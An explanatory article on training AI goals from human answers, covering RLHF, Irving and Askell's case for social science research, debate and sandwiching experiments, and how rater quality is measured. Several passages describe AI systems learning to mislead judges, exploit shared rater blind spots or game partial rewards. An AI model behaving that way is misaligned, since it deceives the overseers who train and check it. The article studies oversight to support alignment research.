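# Learning AI goals by asking people questions, and how the quality of their answers is measured

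## How AI systems are trained on human answers

Learning from human feedback gives an AI system its goals by asking people to judge examples of its behavior. People compare two outputs and record which is better, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. The method grew out of experiments with video games and simulated robots, and it became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that the method can succeed only if people's answers are good, because those answers define the goal.

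The obvious alternative to asking people is to write the goal down. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A programmer usually supplies the reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each thing the system does. In a video game, this number can be the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw no clear way to write a formula that would use a robot's sensor readings to reward it for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If the formula only roughly matches the goal, the system may earn the reward without giving people what they wanted.

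Irving and Askell extend the point to human values, by which they mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, not general aims such as happiness. Rules about values depend on facts about the world. For example, a rule that mentions gender can only be applied by a model that recognises gender, and they cite tests in which commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. People also have intuitions that they cannot turn into rules, and values differ between cultures, legal systems and situations. But someone who could not define a good answer can often still tell which of two answers is better.

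### The training loop

Earlier researchers had already trained simple systems on human ratings. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, treats their paper as the field's primary reference. Their procedure runs in a loop:

1. The system acts in its environment, and the software picks pairs of short clips, one to two seconds long, from what it did.
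2. A person watches both clips and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or passes because no comparison is possible. The recorded choice is a preference label.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels by giving every clip a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores higher. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the loop starts again.

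The reward model saves human time. A system of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, and Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of it. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well with 700 labels as it did with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level on human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

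"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. It also found that people need to be asked questions throughout training. When all the questions were asked at the start, the clips came from a system that could barely play, so the labels held little information about skilled play. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the system behaved strangely in pursuing that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies that repeated the same movements.

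### From choices to scores

A preference label is a choice, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to outputs A and B. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its length. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how often one will beat the other.

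Training starts with the known labels and uses the formula to search for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the training procedure moves the two scores closer together. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it.

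The formula rests on strong assumptions about the person who answers. It places every output on a single scale, so someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. The probability of a choice depends only on the two scores, whoever is answering and however tired they are. Mistakes are assumed to be common when two outputs are close in value and to approach zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues rejected this last assumption because people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy pairs. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

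That correction accounts for carelessness, but not for mistakes that people consistently make in the same direction. If they regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the formula has no term for the error, and the best-fitting scores reward confidence. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that current methods record that one answer is better but not why, so the labels can't be used to find the problem either.

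### Human answers in today's language models

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completed a sentence about the US president in 2006, then continued with fragments about plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

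Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the training loop above applied to language models. The standard method dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first train the model on examples of questions and good answers. They then collect preference labels on pairs of its outputs, fit a reward model to those labels, and optimise the language model against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes labellers as following a policy that tells them what to prefer, so their labels do not always reflect their own taste. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, so it depends on the labels just as much.

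In AI feedback, a language model compares outputs in place of people. In the best-known version, Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges outputs against them. People contribute judgment by wording the principles and checking whether the results are acceptable. One person's decision about a sentence in the principles can affect a very large number of labels.

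Some rewards come from automatic checks, in which a program, rather than a person, tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. People choose the problems and decide what counts as passing beforehand. Lambert describes training with these rewards as the main area of innovation in post-training, and RLHF as now one component among several. Automatic checks only work for tasks with a checkable answer, so someone still has to judge whether advice is tactful or a summary is fair.

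It is hard to tell from outside how much each method contributes to a given product. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process, while *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift towards AI feedback and towards training models on their own outputs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a mixture of methods. Its post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and the company also uses crowd workers for safety evaluation, adversarial testing and what it calls preference selection. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text for reinforcement learning, but "preference data" can include labels from both people and models.

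AI developers probably rely less on direct human labels than they used to, but they still use human judgment. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find it at every stage of current practice, from curating data to auditing finished systems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise traces both RLHF and constitutional AI back to human judgment.

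### When people cannot judge the output

Training on human answers works as long as people can recognise the better output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much people can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can judge others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. With harder tasks, they cannot judge the result unaided, because a flaw in the answer is too subtle to spot or the behaviour is too hard to understand.

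Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the problem as amplifying a weak or sparse human signal until it can reliably supervise increasingly strong AI.

Debate, as described in the 2018 paper, is one such method. Two AI systems receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to challenge the other's weak claims. The systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do.

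Human time also limits this method, so Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model on the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. This is the same training loop used with preference labels, except that the reward model learns from verdicts. When a question concerns more material than a judge could read, the debaters reveal small parts of it as they argue, which works only if they cannot falsify those parts. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

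Irving and colleagues hope that honest debaters will win. This depends on their paper's central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend it against an opponent who is rewarded for showing the judge its flaws. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

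### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans towards Bali, but Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses, and the judge goes to Bali.

The debate leaves out nearly everything that bears on the choice, including the beaches, the flight and the cost. A full treatment would be a tree of every possible argument and reply, which no judge could read in full. The single path is still informative because Alice chose it, wanting to win and free to attack Bali on any ground. Irving and Askell sketch another branch in which she complains of the heat, Bob answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm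 in summer, and Bob wins by pointing out that it is January. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, the failure of her passport objection is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. She also can't escape by switching to Hawaii halfway through, since under optimal play a debater who changes answer concedes the point and loses.

An example from arithmetic shows how much work the judge is spared. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again points to the part with the wrong count, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge does a few additions and subtractions and checks whether that number is prime, instead of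 checking about a million numbers.

The inference from one path to the whole tree is less reliable in the holiday example, and it can fail in two ways. A debater may overlook its best objection and lose a debate it should have won. The judge may also decide the last point incorrectly. In the prime-number game the judge only has to calculate, but the holiday judge has to weigh a passport delay against the weather.

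Two other proposals for scalable oversight date from the same year. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of copies of the current AI system, each working on a smaller part, and the next system learns to reproduce the combined answer. In recursive reward modelling, developers use the training loop to build assistants that help people judge the outputs of the next, more capable system. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols in this tradition assume that a single person can judge each of the smaller questions clearly and correctly, but in hard research tasks human experts are likely to still disagree on some of them.

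## The 2019 argument that alignment depends on answer quality

Preference labels, debate and iterated amplification all depend at some point on a person answering a question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, consider what follows if people answer badly. They divide the alignment of an AI system with human values into three subproblems:

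1. Find a satisfactory definition of human values.
2. Gather data about human values in a way that fits the definition.
3. Find machine learning methods that reliably learn from the data and generalise to new situations.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" leaves the third subproblem to other papers and covers the first two, which concern uncertainty about people. It discusses one person's values, not a group's, because that problem is already hard. It uses "good" to mean what people consider good. Philosophers dispute whether anything is good in a more objective sense, and developers currently have no way to train a system on that kind of good.

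The steps of the argument are spread through the paper. Set out as premises, they are:

1. Nobody can write human values down as rules.
2. Developers therefore have to learn them from data, and the most important data are people's answers to questions about what is better or worse.
3. Developers optimise the system to do well under a model of those answers, so mistakes in the answers can become mistakes in the system's goals.
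4. People do not answer reliably, and the way a question is put affects how well they answer it.
5. Many of these questions still have a right answer, so one answer can be better than another.
6. How well people answer, and what would help them answer better, are facts about people that researchers can only learn from experiments.

Irving and Askell conclude that any intervention that improves people's answers makes aligned AI more likely, whether developers ask people questions directly or use debate. They titled the paper "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" because social scientists know how to run careful experiments on human judgment and most machine learning researchers do not. In 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues made a similar argument about today's language models.

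### Why people give wrong answers

One of the four reasons Irving and Askell give is bias, both in how people reason and in whom they favour. People tend to answer a direct question with a fast, intuitive judgment, which psychologists call Type 1 thinking. Developers would like them to combine it with slower deliberation, called Type 2. The wording of a question also affects the answer. OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions research in which people judged the wrongness of an action differently depending on whether the question contained the word "morally".

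People may also lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, a rater may need to know both medicine and law to decide whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions draw on more fields than any one person has mastered, and a sufficiently advanced AI system could raise questions that need deeper expertise than any human has.

Other questions take too much thought. A rater could know all the rules of chess and still fail to find the best move, and nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in the time it takes to label a pair of outputs.

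Finally, the correct answer may differ between communities. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community, the correct choice may be to return at least half. Researchers could discover this by asking earlier players how much the trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

These problems need different remedies. Information or an expert's help can make up for a rater's lack of medical knowledge, but it may not correct a bias, because a biased rater may already have all the relevant information. Adding raters helps if they guess independently, but not if they share a misconception. If developers average several communities' answers to a question about local norms, the result may be correct in none of those communities.

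### Reflective equilibrium as the target

Despite these failures, Irving and Askell believe that the idea of a right answer is meaningful. They suggest defining alignment by the answer a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as necessary, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. They call this the answer at reflective equilibrium. An actual answer has higher quality the closer it comes to this one.

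The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls proposed the method because people's moral judgments can contain irregularities and distortions. A person starts with judgments made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, looks for general principles that account for them, and adjusts both until they fit together. Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies a broader version of this method to language models. Irving and Askell use the term for an end point that nobody can reach, because it would take unlimited time and knowledge. Developers would need a procedure that approximates it, and Irving and Askell examine debate as a way to do this.

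Their definition assumes that a stable answer would remain once the person's limitations were gone. Sugden, an economist writing about public policy, argues against a very similar assumption in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015). Some behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as distortions of a person's true preferences, which they define as what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden describes this model as placing a perfectly rational agent inside an "error-prone psychological shell".

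One of Sugden's examples is an experiment in which people chose a snack for delivery a week later. Hungrier people were more likely to choose something filling and unhealthy, although their hunger when choosing had no bearing on the day of delivery. Sugden attributes this to attention. Someone choosing between a Mars bar and an apple has to weigh energy and taste against health, and hunger draws attention to energy and taste. To find the "true" preference, a researcher would have to decide how much attention each attribute deserves. Giving every attribute equal attention does not solve the problem, because the researcher must first decide whether health and slimness are one attribute or two. Defining the correct attention as whatever produces the true preference would be circular.

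Sugden adds that correct reasoning may not rank every pair of options, in which case context could still affect the choices of a person who made no mistakes. Researchers also cannot count on experience to remove the inconsistencies. Sugden summarises 25 years of experiments as showing that some of them fade with some kinds of experience.

Irving and Askell quote Sugden's phrase themselves and concede much of the point, saying it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They reply that debate does not require people to have consistent values, because a judge who relies on intuition and emotion can still listen to both sides and be persuaded. They admit it is not obvious that debate works under these conditions.

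Sugden's objection matters little for factual questions, such as whether a program contains a bug, because the correct answer does not depend on what the judge paid attention to. It matters more for questions of value. Researchers can still call an answer worse if it rests on a false belief, or if the person would withdraw it after learning what influenced it. But if a person's answer changes with the context and no mistake explains the change, there may be no better answer to aim for.

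### Inaction as a fallback

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about some questions even at reflective equilibrium, and the future to remain uncertain. They therefore count a system as aligned if it can identify its own uncertainty and chooses actions with acceptable results however that uncertainty is resolved.

A safe action is not always available. A driver whose brakes fail must swerve left or right around an obstacle, even if unsure which to choose. For long-term safety, though, Irving and Askell believe that doing nothing is usually safe. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable on either view or return the question to people for more deliberation. When a decision could be catastrophic, people can delay it and collect more data. Inaction may not be the best choice, but it matches the situation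 of having no powerful AI system.

The fallback depends on detecting the uncertainty. Disagreement among raters is a useful warning, but raters who share a false belief will agree, so their labels won't show that the system should stop.

### Debate as an amplifier

A person who answers a direct question can use only what they know and can work out. Debate might do better, because a judge can follow and check an argument that they could not have come up with. Debate replaces the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?"

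Learning people's reasons may also reduce the number of questions a system needs to ask. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Askell gave the example of a system that has learned that people only like to eat a certain amount at a meal. It never needs to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. Direct questions could provide the same information, but people's reasons may provide it faster. This matters because Askell could not rule out a need for tens of millions of short human interactions.

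However, debate can also make a judge's weaknesses worse. If a judge has a bias and would rather not have it, a debater can point it out so that the judge corrects for it, which makes the verdict a better training signal. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters who confirm it win, training makes them better at confirming it, and the verdicts become more biased than the judge's unaided answers would have been.

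Irving and Askell infer that debate might work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. In her talk, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness" and called the idea speculative. In the 2019 paper, she and Irving call it "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. There could be a very large region between clear success and clear failure, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. Even if the idea is right, they do not know which side of the threshold people are on.

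If the threshold varies, a judge's overall score could be misleading. Someone might judge physics debates well enough for honest debaters to win but reward flattery in political debates.

### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell list seven questions for social scientists. They phrase the questions in terms of debate, but most apply to any method that learns goals from people.

1. How good are people as judges by default, if developers pick them at random and give them no training?
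2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the correct answers?
3. Does a person who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
4. Can training make people better judges, and which kinds work best?
5. Which types of question do people answer well, and does rephrasing help with the rest?
6. Do restrictions on the debaters, such as a rule that they make only calm, factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
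7. How can people work together to judge better, for example by voting, discussing the question or reviewing each other's verdicts?

Whether good judgment transfers between subjects is especially important for safety, because researchers can check a judge's verdicts only where they know the answer, but developers want to use debate where nobody does. If good judgment does not transfer, a judge's record on checkable questions gives little assurance about the rest. Irving and Askell distinguish judgment, the ability to evaluate an argument, from expertise. Expertise often fails to transfer, but judgment might transfer.

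*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several open problems that it credits to the 2019 paper. One is whether to give more weight to the labels of raters who are confident, or whose confidence has proved accurate. Others are whether raters should discuss an output before rating it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer labels.

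### Reasons for optimism and worry

Irving and Askell think this research could succeed partly because its aim is practical. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so an artificial laboratory setting is a drawback for them. AI developers want the best judgments they can get, so they are free to train the judges and drop those who remain unreliable, as long as the selection does not introduce a bias. Psychologists have already found "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals, and Irving and Askell hope that researchers can similarly find or train "superjudges".

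The research also does not need to cover every question. If people judge some topics badly, developers can stop their systems from claiming to answer questions on those topics. Comparing methods may also be enough, because a finding that one form of debate reliably beats another could hold for future systems even if the measured accuracy of each does not. If a method fails, developers learn early that they need another one, or governments learn that they have a reason to slow development.

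Irving and Askell worry most that experiments will show a method working when it does not. The main danger is that debaters will play badly. AI systems could not argue in natural language in 2019, so the two researchers proposed using people as debaters and had tried this informally with colleagues. Developers need to know how a judge performs when both debaters play well. If judges pick the honest debater 90% of the time because the dishonest ones are reluctant or unpractised liars, the result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. They might do far worse against a system that had learned from many thousands of debates which falsehoods they accept. Researchers would have to train the debaters before measuring the judges, and repeat both steps whenever the task changed. Even then, there might be a better strategy for lying that no debater had found.

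Another worry is cost, since aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, some of whom would need training and supervision.

### Does any improvement help?

The conclusion covers "any" intervention that improves answers. Whether it holds for all of them depends on the kind of mistakes people make, as two imaginary pools of raters show.

In the careless pool, each rater gets 10% of questions wrong, and the mistakes are independent of one another. If nine raters vote on each question, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them err at once:

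P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k), summed over k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.0009

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.09% of questions. In about 93% of those cases the vote is five to four, so developers can tell from the split that the answer is doubtful.

In the fooled pool, each rater is more accurate and gets only 5% of questions wrong. But every rater gets the same 5% wrong, perhaps because a certain kind of confident answer fools them all. A majority vote of nine raters is therefore also wrong on 5% of questions, or 500 in every 10,000. The raters are unanimous on each of these questions, and nine hundred raters would do no better than nine.

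The calculation for careless raters is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite in their question about teamwork. By the same theorem, majority voting increases the error rate when each rater is wrong more than half the time. If each rater independently errs on 60% of some type of question, a majority of nine errs on about 73%.

Training a reward model has an effect similar to voting, because the model fits many labels on similar outputs and independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. When most labellers make the same mistake, the wrong label is the most common, and the reward model learns it as if it were correct.

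Optimisation then makes shared mistakes more frequent. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs for a difficult task. The raters approve ten good ones and reject 85 bad ones. The other five are bad in the way that fools everyone, so the raters approve them too. The raters have misjudged only 5% of the outputs, but a third of those they approved are bad. Training makes the system produce more of what the raters approved. If persuasive bad outputs are easier to produce than good ones, their share can keep growing even if the raters get no worse. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell note that it may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

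An intervention can therefore improve answers on average and still do harm. For example, raters might err at random on 10% of questions and share a blind spot covering another 1%. New guidelines cut their random errors to 2% but lead them all to trust outputs that cite sources, which widens the blind spot to 3%. An individual rater's error rate falls from about 11% to about 5%. But the error rate of a nine-person majority rises from about 1.1% to 3%, and a trained system would have more mistakes to exploit.

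The threshold model also weakens the word "any", because debate still fails if judges improve but stay below the threshold. Irving and Askell's sentence can still be true, because it concerns likelihood. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so a more able judge is more likely to be above it. But this assumes that judges improve on the questions that matter and get no worse on others.

The argument thus most strongly supports reducing the mistakes judges share, measured on the outputs a system produces after training against those judges. It also supports reducing random mistakes, provided that shared mistakes do not increase, because developers can learn more from a limited number of labels when those labels contain fewer random mistakes. It does not support making raters more consistent for its own sake. If a few people in the fooled pool saw through the confident answers, a filter that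 removed raters who often disagreed with the majority would remove them.

### Objections and replies

Good answers do not guarantee that a system learns the goal behind them. It could learn to behave well on the kinds of task that people labelled but differently on others. Irving and Askell set this problem aside with their third subproblem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also treats it separately, distinguishing between improving the reward signal on tasks that are hard to supervise and relying on generalisation, which means training on other tasks and predicting how the system will behave on the hard ones. Developers have to predict this behaviour because they cannot evaluate it directly.

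The reply is that better answers remove one cause of failure, even if others remain. Suppose that alignment requires both good enough answers and a learning method that picks up the intended goal, and that these are independent. If the learning method has a 20% chance of success, raising the chance of good enough answers from 50% to 90% raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 18%. Even if the answers were certain to be good enough, the chance of alignment would be only 20%. Better judgment may also help developers notice that a system has learned the wrong goal, at least on tasks where people can assess the behaviour.

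A more damaging objection is that answers may improve in general but not in the cases that optimisation favours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that optimisation will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the same problem for debate. A low error rate on ordinary questions would not establish safety, because trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions that people often get wrong.

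Irving and Askell have a partial reply, since they already ask researchers to measure judges against debaters who play as well as possible. Such a study would look for mistakes under the right conditions. This defends their research programme but doesn't justify the word "any", because most interventions are easier to test on ordinary questions, and an intervention could pass that test without making a trained system safer.

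The last dispute is about which social scientists the title *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* refers to. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking for social science work in AI safety argued that it is misleading to read the title as an invitation to everyone in the social sciences. The post describes the paper's role as one for researchers with roughly doctoral-level training who run quantitative experiments on people, write code and can work with machine learning teams. Its author estimated that zero to two such jobs opened each year, and advised most other social scientists to consider governance, operations or community building instead.

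Commenters disagreed. One thought that the field could absorb more than 5,000 social science researchers over 30 years. Another had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and found sociologists "massively useful" there. The post's author also reported a favourite criticism, that the post treats the number of funded jobs as if it were the number of people needed to work on the problem.

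The paper falls between these readings. Irving and Askell name economics, political science and law among the relevant fields, and they foresee many researchers being involved if the work grows. But their argument is about measuring and improving the human judgments that train AI systems. A sociologist may be valuable to a government team writing AI policy, but this argument is not a reason to hire one.

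## How answer quality is measured

Researchers want to use debate and similar methods on questions to which nobody has an independent answer, so they cannot tell whether a judge's verdict was right. If they had such an answer, they could train a system on it directly and would not need a judge.

To get around this problem, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes testing judges on questions that the experimenter can answer but they cannot. For example, a judge who has not read a story decides between two claims about its plot, and an experimenter who has read it checks the decision. The results are informative about questions that the experimenter cannot check only if good judgment carries over to them. Irving and Askell left open whether it does.

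### Nine conditions for a good task

Irving and Askell list nine conditions that a task should meet:

1. The experimenter knows the true answer independently of the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, so the judge does not know at the start which answer to choose.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise, researchers could simply ask the judge.
4. A full proof of the answer is too long for the debate. If it fitted, one debater could write it out and ignore the other.
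5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw.
6. The liar has no "tells" that an AI system would lack, such as a nervous tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically reliable results.
8. Optionally, the task involves a known bias, so researchers can see whether debate reduces it.
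9. Ideally, the task resembles the questions that people will want AI systems to answer, in fields such as science and ethics.

Several of these conditions conflict. A question has to be easy enough for the experimenter to be sure of the answer but hard enough for a false answer to look plausible. Each further restriction leaves fewer suitable questions and people. Realistic questions need expert debaters, but experts may have little practice at lying. Tasks involving ethical bias often lack an agreed answer.

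Gambles show how a task can meet some conditions and fail others. Suppose the judge must choose between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. Psychologists have studied many biases with choices like this, and the gamble's average payoff, $2.20, is easy to calculate. But the calculation is so short that a debater can write it out in full, which leaves a dishonest debater little room to mislead the judge. Irving and Askell recommend running many different experiments, each covering some of the conditions, although this could miss problems that appear only when the conditions are combined.

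In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed a task that meets most of the conditions on the list. Debaters could read a science fiction story that the judge could not. The researchers used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Debaters could show the judge quotations, which the software marked as genuine, but only up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their statements, so the judge saw both debaters' statements at the same time. The task is weakest on the last two conditions, since it uses short stories about which the judges had no strong opinions.

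Even here, the answer key was imperfect. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated the official answer entirely arguable in 10% of cases and worse than that in another 3%. Michael and colleagues therefore estimated that a perfect judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. They also told judges to choose the answer the question's writer had marked correct, so the experiment partly measured how well judges could guess what the writer had in mind.

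### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a test for situations in which an AI model is more capable than the people supervising it. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The less capable group then tries to match the experts by using the model and the oversight method the researchers are testing. For example, people who know English but hardly any French could try to get good translations from a model, and bilingual people would grade the results.

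The experts take part only at the end. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training process should use no data from them, since nobody will be able to supply such data for a system that exceeds every expert. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the design as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it works, and then the experts check whether they were right. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight method and try again. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

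Bowman and colleagues also ran the first test. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
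| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and about 63% on the story questions. The second row matters because people could beat their unaided score just by copying a model that knows more than they do. But they also beat the model by about ten percentage points, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

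The experiment was easier than the full sandwich design in several ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to work out for themselves whether their strategy was reliable. The researchers also excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because both outscored the model without help and the design requires participants who score below it. Excluding them makes it harder to notice when assistance fails to help.

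*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested more elaborate assistance against a tougher comparison, in which people simply discussed the question with the model, and found no overall advantage. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, with users who cannot fully specify or check the program they want. It compares the results of their supervision with what expert supervision would achieve.

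Sandwiching requires people who are better than the model at the task. When no such people exist, Cotra suggests relying on methods that have already worked in several subjects and for people of several ability levels, because those methods would probably keep working for a model slightly better than the best humans. This is less reassuring for a model that is far better. A commenter on her post was sceptical even of the easier case. Business owners know what a contract should achieve and lawyers know the law, but even after centuries of the two working together, the commenter would expect an owner who also knew the law to get a much better contract.

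### Comparison conditions

An accuracy of 75% after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped, because the judges might have scored 75% without it. The simplest check is to have a separate group answer the same questions unaided. If the groups are comparable, this rules out the explanation that the judges already knew or could guess the answers.

Researchers can also ask each judge for an answer before the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose a statement and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then do both again after reading the debate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about the topic. Comparing each judge's two answers shows how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. Suppose 50 of 100 judges are right before the debate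 and 60 are right afterwards. The debate may have corrected 10 and misled none, or corrected 30 and misled 20. A system trained on the second kind of debate could learn a lot about how to mislead people.

A drawback of asking judges for an answer beforehand is that it may change how they judge. Bowman and colleagues cite research in which teams of people and AI systems did worse when the system gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. Judges who must commit to an answer first may therefore do better than judges in ordinary use.

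In both comparisons, judges may have improved simply because someone who knew the material told them about it, rather than because the debaters argued with each other. Consultancy tests this explanation by having a single adviser, the consultant, argue for one of two answers. Researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round of consultancy allowed as much text as a round of debate.

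They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person has to evaluate one adviser who may be wrong, but consultancy is harsher because a real model may be right more than half the time and is not told to lie. Beating consultancy therefore does not prove that debate would beat current training methods.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added two versions that narrow down the explanation further:

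- In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. This cancels a general tendency to trust or distrust consultants.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees the other's. If debate does better than this, the likely reason is that debaters can reply to each other.

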